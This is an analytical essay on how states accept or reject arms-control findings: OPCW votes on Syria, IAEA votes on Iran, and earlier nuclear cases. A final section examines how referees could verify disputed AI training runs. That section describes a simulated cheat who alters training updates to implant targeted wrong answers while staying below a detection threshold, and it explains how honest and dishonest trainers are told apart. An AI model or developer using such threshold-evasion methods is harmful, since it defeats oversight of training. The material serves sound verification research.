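The penalty that the OPCW's members imposed on Syria in April 2021 was mild by comparison, and they had first given Syria a chance to avoid it. After the IIT's first report blamed Syria for the attacks on Ltamenah, the Executive Council gave the government 90 days to declare the facilities behind those attacks and any chemical weapons it still held, according to *Sanctioning Syria* (2021), an analysis on The Trench, a blog about chemical disarmament. Syria did not comply. On 12 April 2021 the IIT attributed another attack, at Saraqib, to the Syrian air force, and nine days later the Conference voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights.

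The OPCW suspended Syria's vote and its right to stand for election or hold office in the organisation (Arms Control Association, *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*). It had never before suspended a member's rights. Syria's allies objected to the decision as political. Russia's delegate called it "truly a black day" for the organisation (*Statement by the Delegation of the Russian Federation to the OPCW*, 2021). Iran's delegate described a "premeditated scenario" and said it rested on an illegal mandate for the IIT (*Statement by the Delegation of the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2021).

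Russia's loss of its seat on the OPCW Executive Council had a different origin. This first happened in November 2023, when it won 65 votes and needed 66. It ran again each year and won 56 votes in 2024 and 51 in 2025, according to TASS's *Russia unable to regain OPCW Executive Council seat*. TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote* reports that Russia won 46 votes in November 2026, against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia.

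No OPCW team had found Russia responsible for anything when it lost its Council seat, and none has since. Lithuania, which took one of the seats in 2023, said members had come to see aggression against Ukraine and violations of the Convention as incompatible with a place on the Council (Lithuanian Foreign Ministry, *For the first time, Russia fails to be elected*). Ukraine's foreign minister said in 2026 that a state that systematically violates the Convention cannot oversee it (Interfax-Ukraine, *Russia fails for fourth consecutive time to secure seat*).

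Russia's ambassador, Vladimir Tarabrin, replied that countries bound by "bloc discipline" now held more than a third of the Council's seats (TASS, *OPCW Executive Council now one-third controlled by allied bloc*). He is right that these were political votes, cast before any technical body had attributed an attack to Russia. But losing an election is not a judgement of non-compliance. Russia keeps its vote in the Conference, and no state is entitled to win a contested election. Elections are contested when a regional group cannot agree on its candidates, which happened in Eastern Europe in 2025, according to Germany's mission to the OPCW (*Germany at the 30th Conference of States Parties to the OPCW*, 2025).

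### Evidence or alliance

If states voted purely on the evidence, we would expect friends of an accused state to vote against it sometimes. Russia and China have not voted against Syria or Iran in any recent vote on either country. Of the 29 Western members of the OPCW, 28 voted to suspend Syria and one abstained. The Trench attributes much of Europe's steady support to the European Union's coordination of its members.

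The states in between are harder to sort, as the 2021 vote on Syria and the June 2025 vote on Iran show. Argentina and Ecuador voted against the accused state both times, and India and South Africa abstained both times. Brazil voted to suspend Syria but abstained on Iran. Pakistan and Armenia opposed the suspension of Syria but abstained on Iran, while Burkina Faso abstained on Syria and voted against the resolution on Iran. Bloc membership does not explain all of these votes. Some may reflect changing relations between states. Armenia, for example, had moved away from Russia by 2025.

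Some governments also based their votes on issues that had little to do with whether the accused was guilty. In the *Statement by the Delegation of the Islamic Republic of Pakistan* (2021), Pakistan's delegate complained that the "tyranny of numbers" was continuing and recalled that his country had not supported the decision that created the IIT. Mexico also abstained on Syria, although it condemned any use of chemical weapons and supported the OPCW's mechanisms (Torres Córdova, *Statement by Minister Mauricio Torres Córdova*, 2021). Laos abstained later in 2021, when Russia tried to remove mentions of the IIT from the OPCW's annual report, and its delegate said the abstention was "meant to reject" those passages, according to The Trench's *OPCW*. A government that abstains may therefore believe the finding or reject it, so it would be a mistake to count the 34 abstainers as either sceptics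 or silent supporters.

Changes in how states vote are better evidence of motive than a single count. Between the June 2018 vote that created the OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) and the 2021 vote to suspend Syria's voting rights, votes against fell from 24 to 15, and The Trench found no state that switched from yes to no. Botswana and the Philippines went from no to yes, and eight others, including India and South Africa, went from no to abstaining. The IIT had published two reports by then, and these shifts are what one would expect if its evidence had influenced governments. But six states, including Mexico and Nigeria, went from yes to abstaining, and the two votes were on different questions. A government could dislike giving the OPCW a new power and still think that a state found to have used chemical weapons against civilians should lose its vote.

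The votes on Iran are easier to compare. The IAEA's General Conference elects new Board members each September, so the same 35 states voted in November 2025, June 2026 and on 9 September 2026. Over that period, support rose from 19 votes to 23 and abstentions fell from 12 to 8. At least four governments that had abstained came to support a resolution against Iran while the United States, the resolution's main sponsor, was at war with Iran. The simplest reading is that Iran's failure to account for its uranium for ten more months mattered to them, though they may also have yielded to American pressure.

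The earlier fall, from 26 votes in 2022 to 19 in 2024, proves less, because the Board's membership had changed in between.

Alliances also influence states other than Iran's and Syria's friends. In 2004 the Board spared South Korea, an American ally, a finding of non-compliance. Carlson's explanation for that leniency is plausible, but a government in Tehran could easily attribute it to the alliance. Russia and China have not always protected Iran. Either could have vetoed the sanctions that the Security Council imposed on Iran between 2006 and 2010, and neither did. Since then, the evidence of Iranian concealment has grown, and so has Iran's closeness to both countries. Alliance seems to decide the votes of the most committed states, while evidence has some effect on those with less at stake. The second group is large enough to decide whether a resolution gets a comfortable majority, but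 it has no veto in the Security Council.

### What a state risks by agreeing

An accused government has to consider what others will do if it admits to a violation, as well as whether the finding is true. In 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council asked Syria to declare the facilities behind attacks that the government had always denied. Complying would have amounted to confessing and could have exposed officers to prosecution. Syria refused and lost its vote in the OPCW, where it was already being outvoted. This was the smaller loss, and Assad's government would probably have refused however good the IIT's evidence was.

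Iran faced a similar choice over its enriched uranium. It might lose the stock to an air strike if it gave the location, but if it kept silent, the Board would report Iran to the Security Council, where Russia and China could protect it. Grossi said that access would have "positive repercussions" for Iran, but he could not promise that the United States would lift sanctions or stop its attacks. The United States had also left the 2015 deal, which had promised Iran relief from sanctions.

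The threat of attack also makes a state's refusal to admit inspectors weaker evidence that it is hiding something. Suppose that in peacetime a state with something to hide would refuse inspectors nine times out of ten, and a state with nothing to hide once in ten. A refusal would then multiply the odds of concealment by nine. If the threat of bombing led the innocent state to refuse three times out of four, and the guilty state's rate stayed the same, a refusal would multiply the odds by only 1.2. The figures are invented, but the point holds for similar ones.

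This excuse has limits, because long before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear plants, Iran had failed to tell the IAEA where the containers taken intact from Turquzabad in 2018 had gone. The Board's finding of June 2025 rested on failures going back to 2019, so the war cannot explain them. Iran had other reasons for caution in those years, including sanctions and Israeli sabotage, but a state can always find some reason to fear how an honest answer will be used. If that fear excused silence, no safeguards agreement would bind a state with enemies.

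Grossi took account of the risk in November 2026, when he suggested "gradual, technical steps" that would let inspectors return before any wider agreement. If each step revealed only a little, Iran could stop as soon as it judged that the information was being misused. But the Board most wants to know where the highly enriched uranium is, which is also what Iran most fears disclosing, and Iran could not easily reveal it in stages.

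## When findings are accepted: Syria after Assad and earlier nuclear cases

Anyone who judges by famous cases such as Iran and Assad's Syria will overestimate how often states reject findings. Those disputes are well known because they lasted for years and produced votes, speeches and news reports. When a state corrects its accounts after a letter from inspectors, the correction is recorded in a line of an annual report.

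### Counting the quiet cases

Refusals can make up most of the well-known cases even when states accept most adverse findings. Nobody publishes the real figures, so the ones here are invented. If states accepted 90 of every 100 adverse findings, and four in five refusals became well known but only one in twenty acceptances did, there would be eight well-known refusals and four or five well-known acceptances. Nearly two-thirds of the well-known cases would then be refusals.

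A fairer list starts from serious breaches, whether or not a dispute followed. In 2022 Carlson counted eight such cases for the IAEA, made up of the six states the agency had reported for non-compliance plus South Korea and Egypt. Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Assad's Syria resisted. The other four largely cooperated. Romania's new government invited inspectors in 1992 to examine a plutonium experiment that scientists had run in secret under the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu. Libya gave up a hidden weapons programme in December 2003 after talks with the United States and Britain. South Korea admitted its experiments, and Egypt opened its laboratories but disputed how serious its lapses were.

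This list has its own bias, since it leaves out the many small discrepancies that states settle with inspectors before the Board hears of them. Counting those would raise the rate of acceptance. But a state risks almost nothing by correcting a clerical error, so a high overall rate would be little evidence of how a government that fears prosecution or war would respond to a finding.

### The same request to two governments

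Syria after Assad allows an unusually clean comparison with Syria under him. On 24 June 2024 the OPCW wrote to Assad's government asking for information about the 1 October 2016 chlorine attack on Kafr Zeita, a town north of Hama. The IIT offered to meet Syrian officials at a place of their choosing but received no reply.

Assad fled on 8 December 2024. Two months later the OPCW's Director-General visited Damascus with a delegation that included the first IIT member to enter Syria. The new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, promised the investigators full support and unfettered access. The IIT repeated its request in May 2025, and in September Syrian officials gave it information and original documents. The team's mandate and standard of proof had not changed, nor had the 2018 decision that Assad's ambassador called illegitimate, but the new government dropped the ambassador's legal objection.

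In its fifth report, OPCW (2026), published on 21 January 2026, the IIT found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force Mi-8/17 helicopter from Hama airbase, under the control of the Tiger Forces, had dropped at least one chlorine cylinder. The cylinder hit a cave system about 300 metres from a hospital. The gas killed nobody and injured 35 people whom the team could name.

In this case, unlike on Douma, the IIT had the cylinder itself, which the OPCW had kept since April 2017. Laboratories found seven times as much chloride in the rust on its neck as in the rust on its body. In the paint, they found 21 times as much of a compound that forms when reactive chlorine attacks this kind of paint. Liquefied chlorine that escaped at the top and ran down the side would leave this pattern.

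The brass valve helped to date the release. Chlorine gas strips zinc from brass and leaves a red-brown layer of copper, which ordinary corrosion soon covers. Photographs taken about 15 hours after the attack showed this layer, so the valve had been exposed to chlorine recently. Because the IIT also knew of no attack with a similar cylinder since 2014, it ruled out the idea that someone had planted a used one.

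The damage to the cylinder matched a nearly vertical impact at 120 metres per second. After more than 40,000 simulated drops, the IIT's expert concluded that the cylinder had fallen from a slow helicopter above 800 metres, a fast helicopter above 550 metres, or an aeroplane below 150 metres. Twenty witnesses had seen or heard a helicopter.

The new government's help probably contributed little to these conclusions. Security and logistical problems kept the IIT from visiting Kafr Zeita, and its experts expected to learn little from a damaged site nine years after the attack. The OPCW already had the cylinder in storage, and 29 of the 53 witness statements came from the earlier Fact-Finding Mission. The IIT did not specify which conclusions relied on the Syrian documents. Even with those documents, it could not establish who had ordered the attack.

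Cooperation made a much larger difference to the search for leftover weapons. Besides the 26 sites that Assad's government had declared, the OPCW had information on more than 100 others, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*, an account of a Security Council meeting in January 2026. By June Syria had arranged 32 visits to suspected sites and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents, its ambassador told the Council. By November it had handed over more than 100,000 pages, according to Asharq Al-Awsat, and had given inspectors access to witnesses and to places they had never been able to enter. These figures come from Syria, but the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, also described its cooperation as full.

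### The weapons Assad had not declared

In May 2026 an OPCW team found a large quantity of undeclared chemical weapons, along with related materials and documents. Nakamitsu said the weapons included rockets of the type that carried sarin into Ghouta in August 2013 (United Nations, *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*).

In June, Syria amended its declaration to add a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage sites, according to the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), an automatic transcript of a Security Council meeting on 3 September. In August, inspectors checked that the stocks matched the declaration and verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) also reported that this was the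 first such destruction since 2014.

The OPCW had said since 2014 that it could not confirm that Assad's declaration was accurate and complete. The find showed that its doubts were justified. It also lends some support to the attribution of the 2017 sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun because, according to the US delegate, the empty bombs were similar in type to the one dropped there. It does not show who flew the aircraft that day, and it adds almost nothing on Douma, where the weapons were industrial gas cylinders.

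The IAEA reported in 2026 that Assad's government had held undeclared nuclear material, according to UN News' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), and the new government has promised to cooperate on that too.

The OPCW's Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July. RT, a Russian state broadcaster, reported that 67 states supported the decision, which presumably counts co-sponsors from outside the 41-member Council. In September, 19 questions about Syria's original declaration were still open, down from the 26 the United Nations had reported in 2025. Some of them concerned potentially large quantities of warfare agents and munitions. The Council therefore rewarded Syria for cooperating before anyone could certify that it had complied, and gave up a means of pressure that members might want later.

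At the November 2026 Conference, the new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, reported that early that month inspectors had found more equipment, probably for producing or using chemical weapons. Ibrahim (2026), writing for Syria's state news agency in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, reports that she wanted to normalise the handling of Syria's case. Syria asked for a timetable for completing the inspections and ending the exceptional measures against it, according to Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy at OPCW meeting*.

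### Russia's response

Russia's opinion of the OPCW did not change after its ally Assad fell. In January 2026 its delegate told the UN Security Council that the organisation had fabricated evidence and relied on "mock witnesses". In April Russia's own Security Council complained that Britain paid for most of the OPCW's mission in Syria, according to TASS's *Russian Security Council highlights political bias of OPCW technical mission in Syria*.

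On 4 June, Russia's UN ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, responded to the news of the May find. According to Sputnik Arabic, a Russian state outlet, he said the weapons could not count as conclusive evidence without better guarantees of their chain of custody. He argued that it was hard to verify where materials and documents had come from because armed groups had held large parts of Syria during the war. He also accused the Secretariat of systematic violations in its earlier investigations and objected to the rapid destruction of whatever inspectors found.

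Doubts about custody deserve an answer, because the bombs were found seventeen months after Assad's fall with help from a new government that benefits when he is blamed. Destroying weapons quickly keeps them from looters but leaves less for anyone to re-examine. However, armed groups are an unlikely source of aerial bombs, since the IIT found that none of Assad's opponents operated crewed aircraft in 2016. Even if a group had captured the bombs from a government depot, Assad's government would still have failed to declare them.

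In September Russia told the Security Council it was "pleased" with the consensus on Syria's rights. In the same speech its delegate doubted that the weapons belonged to the former government and denied that the Secretariat could legitimately settle such questions. These positions are compatible because Russia had opposed the suspension from the start, whereas the decision's sponsors wanted to restore Syria's rights because Syria had changed. Russia also could not have blocked the consensus, since it had lost its seat on the Executive Council in 2023.

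China took a similar position in June. It praised Syria's cooperation but expressed concern that some of the OPCW's accountability mechanisms had exceeded their mandates, according to Xinhua's *China calls for early resolution of Syrian chemical weapons issue* (2026).

### Evidence or interests

The evidence against Assad's government grew after December 2024, but too late to explain why Damascus changed its position. Al-Sharaa promised the IIT access in February 2025, almost a year before its report on Kafr Zeita and fifteen months before the May 2026 find. The OPCW did not need to convince his government. Raed al-Saleh, the minister who led Syria's delegation to the November Conference, used to attend for the White Helmets, whom Assad and Russia had accused of staging the Douma attack.

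Admitting the facts did this government very little harm, because they incriminated the people it had overthrown. "We are the victims, not the perpetrators," Syria's ambassador told the Security Council in September. By cooperating, Syria regained its vote, attracted foreign help and strengthened its case against Assad's officers. In *The United Kingdom remains steadfast in our commitment to the complete elimination* (2026), the UK government welcomed the arrest of alleged perpetrators of the Ghouta attack, and Syria is preparing a first trial.

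Russia saw the same new evidence, but its interests had not changed and it kept its position. Its forces had fought beside Assad's, and its diplomats had repeated his denials for years. It also faces accusations of using chemical weapons in Ukraine, so it has little reason to strengthen the organisation that might investigate them.

Interests therefore explain the change in Syria better than evidence does. But the new government can still use the findings that Assad's government rejected. Because the OPCW kept the cylinder and the interviews, prosecutors have more evidence, and investigators can check the new government's documents against a record it did not supply.

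Al-Sharaa's government has not yet faced a finding against its own forces. The IIT has attributed attacks only to Assad's forces and Islamic State, both of which the new government counts as enemies. Its behaviour so far is good evidence that it will help expose others, but only weak evidence that it would accept blame itself.

### South Korea, 2004

In August 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that scientists at a state research institute had enriched uranium with lasers in 2000 without declaring it. They had produced about 200 milligrams, enriched to roughly 10 per cent on average and 77 per cent at most. Other researchers had separated less than a gram of plutonium in 1982 and made uranium metal that the government never reported.

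South Korea did not volunteer all of this. It had just brought an Additional Protocol into force, which obliged it to declare more of its research, and the IAEA had already found traces of plutonium at a site in Seoul. But once the IAEA asked specific questions, the government let inspectors in, corrected its records and said the scientists had acted without its authorisation. The Board expressed serious concern in November 2004 but did not report the country to the Security Council. In 2008 the IAEA concluded that all of South Korea's nuclear material remained in peaceful use.

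South Korea could blame the experiments on a few scientists, and the quantities of material were far too small for a bomb. Its nuclear industry also depended on foreign trade, so a long quarrel with the IAEA would have done the country more harm than the embarrassment of admitting the experiments.

### North Korea, 1992–93

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992, and its first declaration stated that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion, in 1990. Inspectors could test this because separated plutonium contains a natural clock. One of its isotopes, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, which then builds up again. If *r* is the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241, the time since separation is approximately

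*t* = (14.3 years / ln 2) × ln(1 + *r*)

A ratio of 0.05 therefore means about one year. The IAEA's samples gave several dates, so North Korea had separated plutonium more than once and might have had more than it declared.

Inspectors asked to visit two sites they believed held waste from this work. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military. In February 1993 the Director General, Hans Blix, requested a special inspection, a procedure for gaining access beyond a state's declared facilities. The Board supported him after seeing American satellite images. On 12 March North Korea announced it would withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the agreement under which it had accepted safeguards.

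The IAEA Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council, which called on it to comply but imposed no sanctions. In June 1993, North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty one day before it would have taken effect. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, it froze plutonium production in return for fuel and two power reactors, and the two governments postponed the disputed inspections for years. The deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

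The measurements were sound, and North Korea had consented to them less than a year before it refused to open the two sites. Refusing also benefited North Korea, at least for a while. It kept the amount of its plutonium uncertain and got a deal that it probably could not have had if it had opened the sites.

### Iraq, 2003

In Iraq, inspectors largely cleared the accused state, but its accuser, the United States, rejected the result. Inspectors returned in November 2002 under a Security Council resolution that the United States had voted for. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Council that after three months they had found "no evidence or plausible indication" that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. Aluminium tubes that American officials had linked to centrifuges were probably for rockets, and documents about uranium purchases from Niger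 were not authentic.

Vice-President Dick Cheney said on television nine days later that he thought ElBaradei was wrong. The invasion began on 20 March. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country afterwards, reported in 2004 that Iraq's nuclear programme had ended in 1991 and that the group had found no concerted effort to restart it.

The IAEA's finding was provisional, since ElBaradei had asked for more time. The nuclear allegation was also only part of the American case, and other inspectors still had open questions about chemical and biological weapons. The United States might therefore have gone to war even if it had believed ElBaradei. But it did not wait for him to finish, and no organ of the IAEA or the United Nations could force it to.

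### What the four cases have in common

| | Syria after Assad | South Korea, 2004 | North Korea, 1992–93 | United States on Iraq, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stakes** | Standing in the OPCW, foreign help | Reputation, nuclear trade | Possible material for a bomb | The case for a war |
| **Power** | Weak and short of money | Rich, with a powerful ally | Poor, but risky to attack | Strongest military in the world |
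| **Prior consent** | Joined the Convention in 2013; voted against the 2018 decision | Safeguards agreement and Additional Protocol | Safeguards agreement, under a year old | Voted for the inspections |
| **Cost of admitting the facts** | Low: they incriminated a fallen rival | Low: tiny quantities, blamed on scientists | High: it would reveal hidden plutonium | High: it would lose a main argument for war |
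| **Response** | Accepted | Largely accepted | Refused | Rejected |

Of the four factors, how much a state stood to lose by admitting the facts best matches how it responded. Prior consent doesn't match, because North Korea had signed its agreement and the United States had voted for the inspections, yet neither accepted the result, while Syria accepted findings from a team whose creation it had voted against. Power enabled the United States to ignore the IAEA, but North Korea refused with far less.

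The match may partly reflect hindsight, because anyone who sorts these cases already knows how they ended. South Korea's embarrassment looks small partly because it confessed. If it had refused, a historian would have found reasons why confessing was dangerous, such as the risk to its alliance with the United States or North Korea's reaction. A fair test would estimate, before the state responds, how much accepting the finding would hurt it.

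Both governments that accepted the findings had little to lose by accepting and needed foreign goodwill, so we cannot tell from these cases which factor mattered more. The government that went to war over Iraq was judging another state's weapons, whereas the others were accused of hiding their own. The four cases are also not a representative sample, because each was chosen for its instructive outcome.

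The list of eight IAEA breaches is slightly better evidence, but it is still small. Half of the states on it largely cooperated. Even if the eight were a random sample, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying rate of cooperation would run from about 16 to 84 per cent.

These cases are too few to show how often states accept findings, but they can disprove general claims. Syria shows that a state that has denounced an investigating body may later work with it. North Korea shows that consent and good measurements are not always enough. Iraq shows that the accused state is not always the one that rejects the findings. A reliable estimate of how often states accept findings would require a record of every discrepancy that inspectors have raised with a state and how the state answered, and the IAEA keeps most of that correspondence confidential.

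## What a referee of a disputed training step would decide

Inspectors in Syria and Iran had to reconstruct events from chlorine traces, rust and uranium particles. A computation is easier to check because anyone with the same starting data and instructions can run it again. If two parties disagree about the result of training a model, a referee can find the exact point where their accounts begin to differ and check only that. The method works only under strict conditions, and a ruling would not settle everything that either side of a treaty dispute would want to know.

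### Why two runs must part somewhere

An AI model can be treated here as a long list of numbers, called parameters. Training starts from an initial list and changes it in small steps. Each step uses one batch of data to calculate how to adjust every parameter so that the model would do better on that batch, then makes the adjustment. A checkpoint is the saved state of the model at a given point. If the initial model, the order of the data and the instructions are fixed, each step should have one correct result.

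Suppose two clerks add up the same column of a thousand figures, write down a running total after each line, and end with different sums. Both started from zero, so there must be a first line where their totals differ. Their totals on the line above are equal, so redoing one addition shows who made a mistake there. Training works the same way. If two parties agree on the starting checkpoint C₀ but disagree on the final one Cₙ, there must be a step that they both start from the same checkpoint Cᵢ and finish with different ones. At least one of them did that step wrongly.

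Computer scientists call a protocol built on this idea refereed delegation. A client without the resources to run a computation delegates it to two rivals, and a referee with little computing power settles any disagreement between them. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) traces the use of a weak judge and two strong rivals, one of them honest, to work from the late 1980s, and reports that one such protocol is now in commercial use. Some blockchains, which are shared public ledgers, also settle disputes about transactions this way.

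Checkpoints can run to many gigabytes, so the parties send the referee commitments instead. A commitment is a cryptographic fingerprint of the data, typically 32 bytes long however large the data is. Changing a single parameter changes the commitment completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different checkpoints with the same commitment. Equal commitments therefore mean equal checkpoints, and a party that has sent a commitment can't switch to a different checkpoint afterwards.

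### From a million steps to one operation

Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) adapted refereed delegation to AI training in *Verde*. Most of them work at Gensyn, a company that wants to spread AI computation across machines whose owners do not trust one another. In their protocol, a client gives the same job to two providers, called trainers. According to Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production*, the trainers first agree on the setup, including the model's structure and the training data. The referee also has the model's structure, its initial parameters and the data, but not the computing power to train the model.

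Each trainer saves checkpoints at fixed intervals and sends the referee a commitment to each one. If the final commitments match, there is no dispute. If they differ, the referee finds the last matching pair before the lists diverge. The trainers then rerun only the interval that follows, save checkpoints more often, and send new commitments. They repeat this until the interval is one step long.

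Take a run of 1,000,000 steps with 100 checkpoints a round, in which the trainers part at step 437,216:

| Round | Steps each trainer reruns | Steps between checkpoints | Last match | First mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 10,000 | 430,000 | 440,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 100 | 437,200 | 437,300 |
| 3 | 100 | 1 | 437,215 | 437,216 |

Three rounds are enough, and each trainer reruns 10,100 steps, about 1 per cent of the original work. The referee receives about 600 commitments, which take up less than 20 kilobytes. With *N* checkpoints a round, each trainer reruns a fraction 1/*N* + 1/*N*² + … of the run, which is under 6 per cent for 20 checkpoints and under 1.1 per cent for 100. For a model with 8 billion parameters, storing the parameters at 20 checkpoints takes a few hundred gigabytes, and storing them at 100 takes a few terabytes.

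The referee could now rerun step 437,216, but even one step of a large model needs a powerful machine. A step consists of many smaller operations, and most of the work is multiplying large tables of numbers. Each trainer lists these operations, with an entry for each one that records what it is, where its inputs come from, and commitments to its inputs and outputs. The checkpoint commitments the trainers sent earlier are computed from these same entries, so neither trainer can now change its account of the step. The referee compares the two lists in order and stops at the first entry that differs.

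What the referee does next depends on how the two entries differ:

1. If they name different operations, or connect them differently, one trainer has departed from the agreed model. The referee looks up the model's structure and sees which.
2. If they give different inputs, the referee checks where the input came from. A parameter must belong to the checkpoint from which both trainers started the step, and only an honest trainer can produce the short proof that it does. An intermediate result must match the output of an earlier operation, and the trainers' entries for that operation are identical.
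3. If they agree on the operation and its inputs but give different outputs, the referee obtains the inputs, performs the operation and compares the result with both claims.

Only the last case requires the referee to recompute anything. Arun and colleagues put the computing resources the referee needs at about a hundredth of what running the model takes. Alternatively, a trainer could attach a mathematical proof that it computed everything correctly, which needs no rival. But producing such a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the job itself. Proving one training step takes about 15 minutes for a network of 125 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

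Verde's guarantee depends on at least one trainer being honest. If both cheat, the referee catches one of them and then accepts the other's wrong result. A commercial client can lower this risk by hiring more trainers who are unlikely to collude. In a dispute between two states, there may be nobody else to hire, and the accuser may have reasons to misreport. A false accusation would still fail, because an honest trainer wins every dispute under the protocol.

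The accuser also has to be able to rerun the training, so it needs the model, the data and enough chips. Gensyn describes a variant that takes less computing, in which one party does the whole run and a verifier repeats a single randomly chosen interval. The verifier still needs the checkpoint and the data for that interval.

### Why honest parties can get different numbers

Refereed delegation also assumes that two honest parties will get identical results, bit for bit, but with ordinary chips they often do not. A chip stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds what does not fit, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the sum. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a common 16-bit format. Adding 65,504 and −65,504 gives 0, and adding 1 to that gives 1. But if the chip adds 1 to −65,504 first, the format cannot hold the exact answer,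 −65,503, so the chip rounds it to −65,504, and adding 65,504 then gives 0.

Chips do thousands of additions at once, and each design groups them differently. Badash and colleagues worked out the grouping by feeding Nvidia chips chosen numbers. The Ampere generation adds sixteen products in two stages, while the later Hopper generation adds them in one stage and keeps one more binary digit. In one short calculation whose exact answer is 0.002, an Nvidia A100 returned 0.0020 and an L40S returned 0.

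These differences are tiny, but every training step starts from the result of the one before, so they can build up over a run. Even a tiny difference changes the commitment, so two honest trainers with different chips would send different commitments, and the search would lead the referee to an operation that both had carried out properly. The referee's chip could match at most one of their results, so an honest party would lose.

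Arun and colleagues prevent this with software called RepOps, which makes every chip do the additions in the same order. The chip then has to do some work in sequence that it would normally do in parallel, which slows it down. Training a model with 1 billion parameters took 67 per cent longer on an A100 and 374 per cent longer on a T4, a chip with less memory.

The RepOps tests used only single chips. Developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly add up one another's partial results, so the order of addition matters between chips as well as inside them. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a training run that extended reproducible arithmetic to several connected machines, with commitments to the model's state along the way. The run cost about five times as much as the same work with optimised software. Few developers would accept that for their largest runs unless a treaty required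 it.

AI developers have their own reason to want repeatable training, since an engineer can't easily trace a failure that doesn't recur. According to *DASH* (2026), deterministic training, in which the same run gives identical bits every time, is becoming standard practice. But one widely used deterministic mode can lower throughput by up to 37.9 per cent. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek made the training software for its V4 model deterministic from end to end. A developer with such software can repeat its own run on its own chips, but a rival with different chips might still get different numbers.

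A referee could instead imitate the trainer's chip. Badash and colleagues wrote software that reproduces Nvidia's matrix multiplication on an ordinary processor, and it matched the chips in all 100,000 random tests. The trainer can then work at full speed, and the referee only has to know which chip the trainer used. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices took 41 to 53 seconds on an Apple processor, which is fast enough for a referee checking one operation but too slow for a rival rerunning thousands of steps. The software also covers only some Nvidia chips and has not yet been built into the training of a whole model.

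### Replacing an exact match with a threshold

Other schemes allow for different chips giving slightly different results, and test whether a difference is small enough for the hardware to explain it. *TAO* (Zhang, 2025) sets an acceptable range for each operation in a network. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to cases where an outside provider trains an existing model further.

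Before the provider starts, someone trains honestly for a short stretch, repeats it on various chips and records how far the results differ. The provider then does the job and commits to checkpoints at regular intervals. Only after that does a random draw select the intervals that a committee will rerun. At the end of each one, the committee members compute the gradient, which is the adjustment that a batch of data calls for in each parameter. They compute it once from the provider's checkpoint and once from their own, and sort the differences by size. The provider passes if, at each of 23 percentiles *p*,

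*P*(*p*) ≤ 3 × *B*(*p*)

where *P*(*p*) is the difference at that percentile and *B*(*p*) is the corresponding figure from the honest reruns. The factor of three is a safety margin. A similar test covers relative differences. Su and colleagues use percentiles because a single total could hide a change concentrated in a few parameters.

They measured the differences between honest runs on ten kinds of chip, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD. They then tried four ways of cheating when training a language model, two classifiers and an image generator: dropping a tenth of each batch, reusing an old update, computing at lower precision than declared, and altering the input data. The test caught every altered interval, and the differences were typically about 700 to 2.4 million times the threshold.

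A better-informed cheat would measure the threshold and stay just below it. Su and colleagues simulated a cheat who altered each update to push the model towards a chosen wrong answer. With no limit on the size of these changes, the attack succeeded on 86 per cent of 100 targets in the language model and on all targets in the two classifiers. When the changes had to pass the test, the attack never succeeded. Ordinary checks of the finished model would have missed the unrestricted attack. In a longer run with the image classifier, all ten targeted answers changed while overall accuracy fell from 93.14 to 93.06 per cent.

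The simulated attack on the language model lasted only 100 steps, though. Over those steps, the typical nudge that passed the test moved the answer about one seventy-thousandth of the way to the target. If the effect kept adding up at that rate without fading, a million steps would move the answer roughly a seventh of the way. Later training might undo the nudges, but a small effect per step is less reassuring over a very long run.

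The threshold sometimes rejects honest work. Without the safety margin, up to 0.433 per cent of honest steps failed. With the margin, the threshold rejected no honest intervals in the tests of cheating, but a threshold set on a mathematics dataset rejected 1.1 per cent of honest intervals from another dataset. At that rate, if the errors were independent, an honest party that faced 25 checks would fail at least one about a quarter of the time.

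With a committee of five rerunning 5 per cent of the work, the scheme added only 14.3 per cent to the computing needed. But with so little rerun, a provider that altered a single interval would escape detection 95 times in 100. To deter cheating, the scheme relies on a deposit that the provider loses if caught, about 493 dollars for the job modelled. A deposit of that size would not deter a government. Su and colleagues also assume that most committee members, and whoever sets the threshold, are honest, and they do not try to detect changes that leave no visible trace in the gradients.

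A referee that uses a threshold instead of an exact test also can't say that an output is wrong, only that it differs by more than honest chips' outputs did in earlier trials. The losing party can then dispute those trials, much as Iran disputed the IAEA's calculation of the uranium missing from its Tehran laboratory.

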